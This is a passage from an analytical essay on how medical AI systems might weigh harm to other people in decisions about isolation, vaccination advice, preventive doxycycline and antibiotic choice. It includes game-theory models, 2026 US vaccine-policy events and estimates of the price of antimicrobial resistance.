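Staff also ignored much of the advice. Of 17 doctors and other practitioners interviewed, 6 said they tended to ignore the alerts and 10 could not recall what the alerts said. Few people followed the handwashing signs. The pharmacists used the model because it fitted into their existing drug reviews, and all 7 of those interviewed had contacted a patient's care team. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, fell by 16%, from 59.2 to 49.6 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. Another broad-spectrum combination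 may have replaced some of it, because use of that combination appeared to rise by about 2 days, though the rise could be chance. Other efforts to reduce antibiotic use were under way, and the earlier year included more COVID-19 patients.

In Michigan, a false alarm led staff to clean their hands more carefully and review the patient's drugs, which could even benefit her, so the hospital could act on weak predictions. The same model would be a poor basis for isolation, since most of the people it flags never develop the infection. Some nurses used it in a way that resembles isolation without the burden. They avoided assigning one nurse to both a high-risk patient and a patient who already had *C. difficile*, though nobody measured whether this helped.

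### What hospitals owe people isolated in error

In the worked example, a hospital that isolated every patient the model flagged would know beforehand that about six in seven were not carriers. Each decision might still be reasonable given what staff knew at the time. But the non-carriers would bear the burden of isolation without posing the danger meant to justify it, and the hospital can plan for them even though it cannot yet identify them.

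Isolation should start with the least restrictive measure that would work. Handwashing restricts the patient least, followed by gloves and gowns, then a single room with the door shut. The isolation rule applies to each step separately, so shutting the door has to prevent enough transmissions beyond those that gloves and gowns already prevent. It may well fail that test for a patient who has been flagged as a possible carrier only by a model and has no wound or diarrhoea to spread the bacteria.

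A patient isolated because of a model's alert also needs a quick way to end the isolation. Under the standard policy in the trial by Huerta and colleagues, patients could leave precautions only after at least two negative nasal swabs for MRSA, or three negative rectal swabs for VRE, each taken a week or more apart. That rule is meant for proven carriers, whose bacteria a single test can miss. It would keep the 98 non-carriers isolated for one to two weeks, but the median stay in the Michigan study was three days, so most would go home before they could be cleared. For someone who has never tested positive, one negative swab should normally be enough to end isolation, and a new alert from the same model on the same data should not restart it.

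The case for compensating tuberculosis patients applies here too, and arguably more strongly to people who turn out not to be carriers. Money could cover losses such as extra days in hospital or a charge for the single room. For most patients, the better compensation is the care that isolation tends to take away. A hospital could set a minimum number of visits per shift, have the system warn staff when an isolated patient's vital signs are overdue, and give her an easy way to call her family. These measures also reduce *B*, so a hospital that provides them can justify isolating people at a lower chance of carriage than one that does not.

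## Vaccination advice and treatment that protects others

Isolation protects other people but burdens the carrier, whereas vaccination usually also helps the person vaccinated. A system whose objective counts only the patient's interests will therefore often recommend vaccination. But a patient gains less from a vaccine when most people around her are already immune, so the system can stop recommending it while the disease is still spreading.

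### Herd protection and its threshold

An immune person is unlikely to catch an infection or pass it on. If enough people are immune, outbreaks die out before they reach most of those who aren't. This herd protection matters most to people whom vaccines can't protect directly, such as young babies and patients with weak immune systems.

The share of immune people needed depends on R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of people is immune and everyone mixes at random, one case infects R0 × (1 − *v*) others. Outbreaks shrink when this number is below 1, which happens when

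*v* > 1 − 1/R0

Measles is one of the most contagious human viruses. KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025) puts its R0, the average number of people one case infects when no one is immune, at 12 to 18. At an R0 of 15, herd immunity requires 93% of people to be immune. Two doses of the vaccine prevent 97% of infections, so about 96% of people would need both doses to reach that threshold.

In the United States, 92.4% of children entering kindergarten in 2025 had both doses, but KFF reports a range from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. If each state's whole population were vaccinated at the same rate as its kindergarteners, one infected person would infect an average of about 4 others in Idaho and 0.6 in West Virginia. Real outbreaks are more uneven because unvaccinated families often live near one another.

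*Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the United States had recorded 6,039 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by 24 November, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. The Pan American Health Organization had withdrawn the country's measles elimination status a week earlier. The CDC counted 12 deaths, while state figures indicated at least 15 (*US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality*, 2026). In 96% of cases, the patient was unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

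### The vaccination game

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, examined what happens when parents decide about vaccination out of self-interest. Let *r* be the harm parents expect from the vaccine, divided by the harm they expect from catching the disease. Let *i* be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease. A parent who thinks only of her own child vaccinates if *i* is greater than *r*.

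The value of *i* depends on what other parents do. In a standard model, the vaccine works perfectly and the disease circulates at a steady level, so each case infects exactly one other person. This requires a share 1/R0 of the population to be still susceptible, and all of those people are unvaccinated. The chance that an unvaccinated child catches the disease is then

*i* = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − *v*))

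Parents stop vaccinating when *i* has fallen to *r*, which happens at a coverage of

*v* = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − *r*))

Vaccine coverage stops below the herd immunity threshold whenever *r*, how bad parents think the vaccine is relative to measles, is above zero. If R0 is 15 and *r* is 0.1, coverage stops at 92.6% instead of 93.3%, and about 7 in every 1,000 children would still catch measles.

In the same model, the share of all children who catch the disease is (1 − *v*) × *i*, which equals 1 − *v* − 1/R0. Each extra vaccination below the threshold therefore prevents one infection on average, either in the vaccinated child or in someone else.

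| Coverage | Infections prevented in the vaccinated child | Infections prevented in others |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 92.6% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Near the threshold, a patient-only objective leaves out nine-tenths of the benefit. A system with an integrated objective would recommend vaccination if *i* + λ × (1 − *i*) is greater than *r*. With *r* at 0.1, a λ of 0.1 is enough for the system to recommend vaccination up to the threshold. The measles vaccine is much safer relative to the disease than this example assumes, so a smaller weight would be enough. People who disagree about how much strangers should count in antibiotic decisions could still agree that the system should recommend vaccination.

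The game explains why self-interest alone may not eliminate a disease, but it doesn't explain coverage as low as Idaho's. Self-interested parents would stop vaccinating at 75% coverage only if they thought the vaccine was almost three-quarters as bad as measles. Distrust, difficulty getting to a clinic and mistaken beliefs about risk are more plausible causes than free-riding on other people's vaccinations. Bauch and Earn also found that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more for highly contagious diseases such as measles. After a scare, coverage is hard to restore even if parents' fears subside.

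In an earlier paper, *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) found a similar problem with smallpox. If people decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated, the level of herd protection may differ from what is best for the population.

### Personal advice from current infection rates

A system that uses current infection rates to estimate a child's risk could do much worse than the parents in the game. After the United States eliminated measles in 2000, it usually recorded fewer than 200 cases a year, as the Associated Press reports in *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (2026). In a country of about 340 million, that is roughly one case a year for every 1.7 million people. An unvaccinated child's risk was higher than average, but even at 20 times the average it would have been 1 in 85,000 a year.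 A system that counted only the coming year's risk could calculate that a likely day of fever after the vaccine outweighed the benefit.

The risk was that low because most other parents had vaccinated their children. If the system gave millions of parents this advice, the number of unprotected children would grow for years before infection rates rose noticeably. The advice would change once an outbreak began, but children who had missed their doses would already be exposed. In 2026 the number of cases was about 30 times the old yearly level.

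Developers could instead estimate the child's risk over her whole life, including how vaccination coverage is likely to change. That estimate has to include the effect of the system's own advice on coverage. If the system tells every parent to skip the vaccine, nearly every child eventually catches measles, so the advice is bad for each of them. If it tells every parent to vaccinate, the disease disappears and any one child would do slightly better without the vaccine. So giving every parent the same advice can't meet a strictly patient-only objective. The system would have to tell about 7 parents in 100 to skip the vaccine, even though their children were no different from the rest.

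As with antibiotics, developers can avoid this problem by using a model of how the disease spreads to add up outcomes across all the system's patients, though the total would still leave out people the system doesn't serve.

### Britain's decision on healthy teenagers

In September 2021, Britain had to decide whether to offer COVID-19 vaccines to healthy children aged 12 to 15. Its Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) focused mainly on benefits and harms to the children themselves. JCVI (2021) estimated these effects for every million doses:

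| | First dose | Second dose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions prevented | 87 | 6 |
| Intensive care admissions prevented | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Cases of a rare inflammatory syndrome prevented | 15 | 13 |
| Cases of myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) caused | 3 to 17 | 12 to 34 |

The committee concluded that the benefits were marginally greater than the known harms, but not by enough to justify offering the vaccine to every child. The long-term effects of myocarditis were still uncertain. The committee also noted that the British public values safety more than benefit in childhood vaccination.

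The committee's central judgement was that the benefits of vaccination outweighed the harms for children, so a system that maximised each child's expected health would have recommended it. The committee wanted a larger margin of benefit before recommending vaccination to everyone. Two advisers who both consider only the patient can therefore disagree, because they differ on how to treat uncertainty and how much extra weight to give a harm caused by the vaccine.

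The committee thought any effect on transmission might be fairly small, since the vaccine was less effective at preventing infection with the Delta variant. But it had already recommended vaccinating children aged 12 and over who lived with someone with a weak immune system. It was more willing to recommend the vaccine when a particular person close to the child would benefit.

Ministers then asked the country's four chief medical officers to take a broader view. In *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021), the UK Chief Medical Officers recommended offering every child in this age group a first dose. They expected vaccination to reduce outbreaks in schools, and so reduce the harm to children's health and prospects from missed lessons. Ministers accepted the advice the next day, as Zahawi (2021) announced in *2021 Statement on the Covid-19 Vaccine for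 12-15 Year Olds*.

The medical officers counted indirect benefits only to 12 to 15-year-olds, so they included benefits to a child's classmates but not to her grandparents. Developers of an integrated objective would also have to choose whom to include. The medical officers' decision also shows that effects on others can include lost schooling, which an objective limited to infections would omit.

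### America's move towards individual decisions

In the United States, officials and doctors disagree about which vaccines every child should get. In January 2026 the federal government cut the number of diseases for which it routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 18 to 11, according to HealthDay's *Federal Judge Pauses Kennedy's Changes to Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). Medical societies had already sued over changes to vaccine policy. On 16 March a federal judge suspended the new schedule and overturned a May 2025 directive on COVID-19 vaccines, according to the plaintiffs' announcement in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

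On 10 August, President Trump signed an order with a new list of recommended childhood vaccines. The White House's *DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS* (2026) recommends vaccines against 11 diseases, including measles, for all children. It leaves others, such as those against influenza, rotavirus and COVID-19, to "shared clinical decision-making", in which a doctor and family decide together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) says this gives parents more information and choice.

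The order did not settle the dispute. It does not immediately change what insurers must cover, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Jaxen, a commentator who supports the order, wrote in November in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (2026) that the government was appealing the judge's suspension of its vaccine advisers but not the suspension of the January schedule. In late October, the government was still asking a judge in California to dismiss a separate lawsuit by several states, as Berg reports in *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul* (2026).

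A developer therefore can't avoid the question by telling a system to follow official advice. In response to the January changes, more than 200 organisations said they would follow the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule instead of the government's. Someone has to choose which schedule the system follows, and that choice affects how much protection other people get.

The order does not categorize vaccines by how much they protect other people. It recommends the tetanus vaccine for every child, although tetanus does not spread from person to person, and leaves the influenza vaccine to individual decisions, although influenza does. Its lists come largely from what other rich countries recommend. Those countries may already have considered herd protection, but a doctor discussing an influenza vaccine with one family has to bring it up again, and an AI system designed to consider only the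 patient would leave it out.

These changes probably did not start the measles outbreaks, which began in early 2025. Both the January schedule and the August order kept the measles vaccine for all children. Coverage among kindergarteners had also been falling for years, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026). But the August order favours replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate ones. These would be given at separate visits where feasible, which would give families more chances to miss a dose.

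Florida's health department wants to end school requirements for four vaccines, including the one against chickenpox. CBS News' *Family physicians ask administrative court to halt Florida's plan* (2026) describes a legal challenge by a group of doctors, a school nurse and a 70-year-old with leukaemia who is vulnerable to viruses. The state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, argues that public health is stronger when parents make active choices. The patient with leukaemia would bear some of the risk from those choices but has no say in them.

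### Stating, counting and persuading

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her healthy eight-year-old should get an influenza vaccine. The child's grandfather lives with them and has leukaemia. The chatbot can tell the mother that a vaccinated child is less likely to infect him. It can also include this benefit to him when deciding what to recommend, which could change its recommendation from "optional" to "yes". It can also try to persuade her by choosing the arguments and tone most likely to make her agree.

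A chatbot with a patient-only objective can tell the mother about the benefit to her father, because she decides how much his safety matters. If the chatbot itself counts that benefit, its λ must be above zero, and it should disclose this, as it should for antibiotics. Persuasion is a separate issue because a chatbot could also press her to do something purely for the child's benefit.

Developers should be especially careful about rewarding a chatbot for each vaccination, because this would train it to increase the number of vaccinations rather than to improve anyone's health. It would not be rewarded for mentioning that the measles vaccine contains a live virus and is unsafe for children with severe immune deficiencies.

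Explaining herd protection can make people more willing to get vaccinated, even though it could also show them that they can rely on others. Cornelia Betsch and colleagues found this in an online experiment with about 2,100 people from Asia, Europe and North America, published in 2017 as *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*. The effect was larger in the Western samples, where willingness was lower to begin with. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so it is weaker evidence about whether they would get vaccinated.

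A trial in Chinese schools came closer to measuring behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake among middle school girls* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Hou and colleagues randomly assigned groups of parents either a chatbot or no chatbot. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancers. Among about 2,700 parents, roughly 7% of those offered the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment within two weeks, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the difference could have come from the extra attention to the vaccine, which a leaflet might also have provided.

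In *Conversations with AI chatbots increase short-term vaccine intentions but do not outperform standard public health messaging* (2025), Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to read official material about the HPV vaccine, talk to one of two chatbots for three minutes, or receive no message. The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with no message, but did no better than the official material. The chatbots' effect had faded after 15 days, while the official material's effect lasted at least 45 days.

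Neither chatbot trial tested whether mentioning the benefit to other people affected uptake, so they don't show that a developer must choose between honesty about that benefit and higher uptake. The British medical officers' advice suggests a sensible limit on persuasion when the patient's own benefit is small. The officers wanted families to understand both the benefits and the side effects, and didn't want anyone to stigmatise those who refused.

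### Preventive doxycycline

Some medicines both protect other people and put them at risk. The antibiotic doxycycline, taken within three days of sex without a condom, can prevent chlamydia, syphilis and, less reliably, gonorrhoea. Preventing these infections also stops patients from passing them to partners, but each dose favours resistant bacteria.

Let *P* be the net benefit to the patient, *G* the benefit to others from reduced transmission and *H* the harm to others from resistance. An integrated objective recommends the drug if

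*P* + λ × (*G* − *H*) > 0

Giving other people more weight therefore favours the drug if *G* is larger than *H*, and counts against it if *H* is larger.

The evidence for *P* is strong among people at high risk. In *Postexposure Doxycycline to Prevent Bacterial Sexually Transmitted Infections* (2023), Luetkemeyer and colleagues randomly assigned 501 men who have sex with men and transgender women in San Francisco and Seattle to take doxycycline after sex or receive standard care. Among participants also taking medicine to prevent HIV, tests found an infection at 10.7% of quarterly visits with doxycycline and 31.9% without it. A trial among young women in Kenya, published the same year, found no clear benefit, but hair samples suggested that many of them had not taken the drug.

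Figures from San Francisco suggest that *G* can also be large. Sankaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that after the city began recommending preventive doxycycline in 2022, chlamydia and early syphilis in the eligible groups fell to about half the forecast level. Gonorrhoea rose above its forecast. This comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in testing or sexual behaviour.

The evidence on *H* is harder to interpret. In the trial by Luetkemeyer and colleagues, 5 of 13 gonorrhoea samples from people assigned to doxycycline were resistant to drugs of its type, compared with 2 of 16 from people not assigned to it. These numbers are small, and the drug would raise the resistant share just by preventing infections that respond to it. Helekal and colleagues found that the share of US gonorrhoea samples carrying a gene for high-level resistance rose from under 10% in 2020 to over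 30% in early 2024. Doctors usually treat gonorrhoea with a different antibiotic, so this resistance does little direct harm to treatment. The harm would be greater if it spread alongside resistance to the drugs doctors rely on, or if preventive use also favoured resistance in other bacteria, such as staphylococci that cause skin infections.

In 2024 the CDC advised doctors to discuss preventive doxycycline with men who have sex with men and with transgender women if they had a bacterial sexually transmitted infection in the past year. These patients are more likely to catch another infection and pass it on, so each dose has a larger *P* and *G*. The harm from resistance probably depends less on the patient's risk. A system could therefore use the same λ for everyone and recommend the drug to someone with several recent infections but advise against it for someone with one steady partner.

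## Putting a price on the resistance one prescription causes

To use the rule for the running case, 0.15 × *L* − *F* > λ × *H*, a developer needs a number for *H*, the harm to others. *H* is the price of resistance for the broad drug minus the price for the narrow one. Economists estimate these prices by working out what resistant infections cost a country and dividing the total among the antibiotics people take. Their estimates for a single course range from less than a dollar to more than $100.

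### Dividing a country's costs among its prescriptions

Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*, priced eight classes of antibiotic in the United States and Thailand. They looked at five kinds of resistant bacteria. For each kind, they added the extra cost of treating resistant infections to the production lost when patients die. They multiplied this total by a factor meant to represent the share due to human antibiotic use. Then they divided by the number of units (tablets, capsules or ampoules) that people consumed of the drugs thought to promote that kind of resistance. The price of one unit of a drug is the sum, over all the bacteria it affects, of

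share due to human use × (treatment cost + lost production) / units consumed

MRSA in the United States is an example. About 80,000 infections at an extra $1,415 each cost $114 million. Shrestha and colleagues valued each death at ten years of average national income, with a small reduction for later years, so the 11,285 deaths cost $5.9 billion. Multiplying the $6.0 billion total by 0.37, their factor for human use, gives $2.2 billion, and dividing that by 4.8 billion units gives $0.46 per unit.

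Quinolones, the class that includes ciprofloxacin, count as a cause of resistance in all five bacteria. The other four bacteria add $0.16 per unit, which brings the price to $0.62 per unit, or $17.4 for a course of 28 units. Deaths account for about 98% of this price, and treatment costs account for 2%.

| Drug class | US price per course | US range | Thai price per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinolones | $17.4 | $2.1 to $51.2 | $19.5 |
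| Narrow-spectrum penicillins | $18.6 | $2.2 to $54.9 | $2.8 |
| Broad-spectrum penicillins | $9.3 | $1.1 to $27.4 | $10.4 |
| Carbapenems | $2.7 | $0.4 to $7.6 | $12.8 |

The ranges come from varying two inputs: the years lost per death, between 5 and 20, and the factor for human use, within its margin of error.

Some of these prices are the opposite of what a doctor would expect. In the United States, the narrow-spectrum penicillin costs others more than the quinolone does. The carbapenem, which doctors save for severe infections, costs them least. The penicillin is cheaper per unit, but its course has about 40 units. It also counts as a cause of MRSA, which accounts for most of the US cost. In Thailand, MRSA kills fewer people, and each death counts for about a tenth as much because average income is lower. Valuing deaths by average income is a normal way to measure lost production, but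 it would be a strange way for a medical AI system to weigh harm to people other than the patient.

### The running case with a price

Suppose that if the woman's first drug fails, she is ill for three more days, and that each of those days is worth 30% less than a day in full health. Her loss is

3/365 × 0.3 = 0.00247 QALYs

At $100,000 per QALY, *L* is $247, so each percentage point of extra effectiveness is worth about $2.47 to the patient. Suppose harm to others counts in full (λ is 1), the narrow drug does no harm to others, and *F*, the patient's own later risk, is zero for now. With the resistance from one broad prescription priced at $17.4, the system recommends the broad drug only if it is at least 7 percentage points more likely to work. In the running case it is 15 points more likely to work, a benefit worth $37, so she gets the broad drug.

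But the broad drug would need an advantage of only 0.9 points at the bottom of the range, $2.1, and 21 points at the top, $51.2. The uncertainty in the price alone can therefore reverse the recommendation. A smaller λ doesn't remove the problem, because the system would still choose the narrow drug at the top price for any λ above about 0.72.

Several details of the calculation matter almost as much. A simple bladder infection usually needs only about three days of ciprofloxacin, or six tablets instead of 28. Six tablets would cost others $3.7, so an advantage of 1.5 points would justify the broad drug. Nitrofurantoin, the narrow drug, is not among the eight classes, and setting its price at zero favours it. If it had the same price as a narrow-spectrum penicillin, the system would prefer the broad drug even when both worked equally well.

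The calculation also values the woman's health more highly than other people's lives. It counts a year of her full health as $100,000, but a year lost by someone who dies of a resistant infection as about $57,000, the average US income per person. If both counted as $100,000, the price of the quinolone course would rise to about $30, and the advantage needed to about 12 points. Adding the 3 points estimated earlier for the woman's own risk of a resistant recurrence brings the total to 15, which would make the two drugs almost exactly equal.

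### How far other estimates differ

In *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016) estimated that the resistance caused by an average US outpatient antibiotic prescription costs $13, with a range of $3 to $95. Hospital stays account for $9, and the rest goes to more expensive drugs and stewardship programmes. To get the $9, they started with the $41 billion a year that hospitals spend on resistant infections and attributed 35% of it to the resistance itself. They then assigned a fifth of that to human use, because animals receive about 80% of US antibiotics by weight. This assumes that a kilogram of antibiotics given to animals does as much harm to people as a kilogram given to people. If animal use did no harm to people, the $9 would be about $44.

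Michaelidis and colleagues had no data on how much more harm broad-spectrum drugs do than narrow-spectrum ones, so they tried assuming twice as much. This gave a price of $17 for a broad-spectrum drug and $9 for a narrow-spectrum one. The running case depends on this $8 difference, which rests on a guess.

Shrestha and colleagues cite higher estimates. In a German hospital, one daily dose of a second-generation cephalosporin cost others €5, and one of a third-generation cephalosporin, which acts on more kinds of bacteria, cost them €15. A week of the third-generation drug would therefore cost others €105, compared with $8.7 for a course of cephalosporins in Shrestha and colleagues' own US estimate. They also cite a US estimate of $35 for a course of amoxicillin, in 2003 dollars.

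Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Antimicrobial resistance as an economic externality*, modeled a Pigouvian tax on antibiotics, which charges the buyer for the harm that a purchase does to others. In their model, based on European data, the best tax is about $0.775 per dose, or $21.70 for 28 doses, and the best level of use is about 8.6% below the current one. They would spend the revenue on diagnostic tests and stewardship.

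The highest recent estimate comes from Oppong, Gill and Roy (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*. They began with a projection that resistance would cost the world economy $100 trillion over 35 years. They divided the yearly average by about 8 billion prescriptions to get $357 (£286) each, then reduced this to £106 (about $132) to allow for causes of resistance other than human use of antibiotics. The reduction matches the factor of 0.37 that Shrestha and colleagues calculated for MRSA.

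| Estimate | Price for one broad course | Advantage needed in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelidis and colleagues, broad minus narrow | $8 | 3 points |
| Shrestha and colleagues, US quinolone | $17.4 | 7 points |
| Jana and colleagues, 28 doses | $21.7 | 9 points |
| German hospital, one week | €105 | More than 40 points |
| Oppong and colleagues, any antibiotic | $132 | 54 points |

These prices cover different drugs, places and kinds of cost, so not all the differences between them are disagreements. But a developer looking for a published price could choose any of them, and the choice would decide which drug the woman gets. Holmes and Hughes (2019), in *Challenges for Economic Evaluation of Health Care Strategies to Contain Antimicrobial Resistance*, call prices calculated by dividing a global total by the number of prescriptions "rudimentary". Oppong and colleagues themselves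 write that economists have not agreed on a method.

The totals being divided are uncertain too. *Quantifying the economic cost of antibiotic resistance* (Jit, Ng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 110 studies of what resistance costs, of which 95 took place in hospitals and 91 covered only high-income countries. Most compared patients who had resistant infections with similar patients who did not. But a long hospital stay can be a cause of a resistant infection as well as a result of it, because it gives the patient more time to catch resistant bacteria. A study that ignores this will overstate the cost.

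### Using a correlation as a share

Shrestha and colleagues had no direct measure of how much resistance human antibiotic use causes, so they calculated the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. They used the correlation as the share of the cost of resistance due to human use. For MRSA the correlation was 0.37, so they attributed 37% of the cost to human use.

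A correlation can't show how much of the cost of resistance is due to human antibiotic use. Suppose that whenever one country used twice as many antibiotics as another, its resistance rate was 20.2% instead of 20%. If every country fitted this pattern exactly, the correlation would be 1, and the formula would attribute the whole cost to human use, even though halving antibiotic use would hardly reduce resistance. The correlation could also be low when antibiotic use causes most resistance, if poor data or differences in hygiene hide the pattern.

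The correlations are also imprecise. The correlation for *E. coli*, the usual cause of bladder infections, is 0.27, with an uncertainty range of −0.03 to 0.53. An earlier comparison of 14 European countries found a correlation of 0.74, which would nearly triple the part of the price that comes from *E. coli*.

Using an antibiotic more increases resistance to it, and doctors then prescribe it less because it works less well. Dubois and Gökkoca (2025), in *Antibiotic Demand in the Presence of Antimicrobial Resistance*, found that French family doctors treating bladder infections between 2002 and 2019 responded to resistance in this way. A simple correlation between use and resistance mixes the two effects and can make antibiotic use look less harmful than it is.

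Dubois and Gökkoca used sales of veterinary antibiotics to isolate how doctors respond to resistance. French campaigns reduced these sales for reasons unrelated to bladder infections in people. The campaigns could therefore change resistance without directly changing what family doctors prescribed, and any later change in prescribing was probably a response to resistance. In a separate model, Dubois and Gökkoca estimated how resistance depends on past resistance and on past antibiotic use in people and animals. Setting a price requires an estimate of this second kind, because the price depends on how resistance would change if use changed.

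### The harm of one more course

Even a perfect estimate of the share due to human use would give only the average harm per course, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know the marginal harm, meaning the harm added by one more course. The difference between the two depends on how harm rises with use.

Suppose 10 million courses of antibiotics a year cause $100 million of harm, an average of $10 each. If harm rises in proportion to use, one more course also adds $10. If harm rises with the square of use, so that doubling use quadruples harm, one more course adds $20. If nearly all the bacteria are already resistant, one more course adds almost nothing, even though the average is still $10. A published price based on the average could therefore be half the correct price or far too high.

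Some costs don't depend on individual prescriptions. The $13 estimated by Michaelidis and colleagues includes $1 for stewardship programmes, but one more woman taking ciprofloxacin doesn't lead a hospital to hire another pharmacist. Jia and Ma use a definition closer to what a doctor needs. In their model, the cost of resistance is the rise in future treatment costs caused by using the drug now.

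Resources' *Fighting antibiotic resistance* points out that the price should also be reduced by the benefit to others when a cure stops an infection from spreading. Morton, Colson and colleagues add in *How should the value attributes of novel antibiotics be considered* that using one antibiotic can reduce the pressure on bacteria to resist another. A woman who takes ciprofloxacin instead of nitrofurantoin, for example, helps keep nitrofurantoin effective. Morton and colleagues think the science is not yet advanced enough to calculate this benefit and suggest asking a panel of experts to estimate it.

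For the same reason, a developer can't price one drug in isolation. When Dubois and Gökkoca simulated a ban on fluoroquinolones for bladder infections, some prescriptions moved to other broad-spectrum drugs instead of the narrow-spectrum one. A system that put a high price on ciprofloxacin alone could cause the same shift.

### Counting the patient twice

The price of resistance is supposed to cover harm to other people, but national totals count everyone with a resistant infection, including some who took the antibiotic themselves. If the system already counts the woman's own later risk as *F*, adding the full price counts part of that risk twice.

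With *L* at $247 and *F* at 3% of it, her own later risk is worth about $7.4. That is large relative to the $17.4 price, but the overlap between the two is probably much smaller. Most of the price comes from deaths, while *F* represents a second bladder infection that the usual drug doesn't cure, and a national total based on serious infections includes few of those. The overlap would be larger for a frail patient in hospital, whose next resistant infection could easily cause one of the deaths in the total.

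A developer could avoid double counting by estimating the harm to the patient separately from the harm to everyone else. If only a national total is available, the developer could subtract the expected share that falls on people who recently took the drug. The developer should subtract this share from the price instead of from *F*, because the patient's own risk depends on her history, while the price is the same for everybody.

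### Why last-resort drugs look cheap

A system that used the US price of $2.7 for a course of carbapenems would recommend them freely, which would be dangerous because they are among the last drugs that work against some hospital infections. The price is low because Shrestha and colleagues calculated it from the number of people already suffering from resistant infections. In their US data, carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter* and *Pseudomonas*, two bacteria that infect hospital patients, caused only 940 deaths a year. Resistance to a drug that still works nearly everywhere causes little harm today, even though losing that drug would do the most harm later.

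Shrestha and colleagues recognise this problem, and write that a price based on future resistance might be more relevant but would need many more assumptions that people could dispute. Jit and colleagues found that most cost estimates do not account for the future, and that those that do can still leave out the worst outcomes. For example, organ transplants and chemotherapy could become too risky if no antibiotic worked, and nobody had yet quantified that.

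Economics Observatory's *The challenge of antimicrobial resistance* compares the effectiveness of antibiotics to a natural resource that people use up. The cost of using some today is the benefit someone could have had from it later. This cost is highest when no substitute is left, a situation Chehrazi, Cipriano and Enns (2019) model in *Dynamics of Drug Resistance*.

A simpler approach is to base the price on the cost of replacing the drug. *Antimicrobial sensitivity* suggests taxing veterinary antibiotics based on the cost of developing new ones. If a replacement costs $2 billion to develop, and doctors can prescribe 200 million courses of a common drug before it fails, each course uses up $10 of that cost. If a last-resort drug with the same replacement cost fails after a million courses, each uses up $2,000. These numbers are invented, but they rank the drugs more sensibly than the current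 burden does. The method would still set the price too low if scientists could not find a replacement, or if many patients died before one arrived.

### Harm that arrives decades later

A price based on the future needs a way to compare harm in 30 years with harm today. Economists usually discount future harm, which means reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. With a discount rate *r* and a delay of *t* years,

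value today = future harm / (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of harm in 30 years | Value today of $100 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $74 | $37 |
| 3% | $41 | $5 |
| 5% | $23 | $0.76 |

Suppose the broad drug causes $60 of harm to others, all of it in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1%, that harm is worth $45 today, and the broad drug would need an advantage of 18 points. It would need 10 points at 3% and about 6 at 5%. Its advantage for the woman is 15 points, which is too small at 1% but large enough at 3% or 5%. Two developers who agree on every fact about resistance and on the value of λ could therefore still recommend different drugs because they use different discount rates.

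Holmes and Hughes report that people typically discount their own future health by 3% to 6% a year, and that the British government uses 3.5% for public projects. One argument for discounting is that money can earn a return. If $41 invested today at 3% grows to $100 in 30 years, spending more than $41 now to avoid $100 of harm in 30 years seems wasteful. Another argument is that if a health programme's future costs are discounted but its future benefits are not, the programme always looks better starting next year, so it never starts.

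One argument against discounting future harm is that a person who dies of an untreatable infection in 30 years loses as much as someone who dies of one today. Health can't be saved and invested like money, and the money saved by using an antibiotic freely may never reach the people harmed by that use. People's impatience about their own health is also a poor guide to how much to discount, because resistance mostly harms someone else. A woman may choose to accept more pain next year for less pain today, but both pains are her own. Holmes and Hughes point out that researchers studying time preference would therefore have to ask people about the future health of others.

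They suggest that a discount rate of zero, or even a negative one, might suit antibiotics, because antibiotics may become more valuable as fewer of them work. Including that change in the estimate of future harm would be clearer. A developer who both raised the estimate and used a negative discount rate would count the growing scarcity twice.

The estimate can also include the chance that new drugs or vaccines will make today's resistance harmless. If that chance were 2% each year, the probability that the harm still mattered after 30 years would be about 55%. A developer could reduce the expected harm accordingly and still use a discount rate of zero for health. Clinicians could then challenge the 2% with evidence about drug development, and the discount rate would express only a judgement about how much people in the future should count.

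### When the price changes the decision

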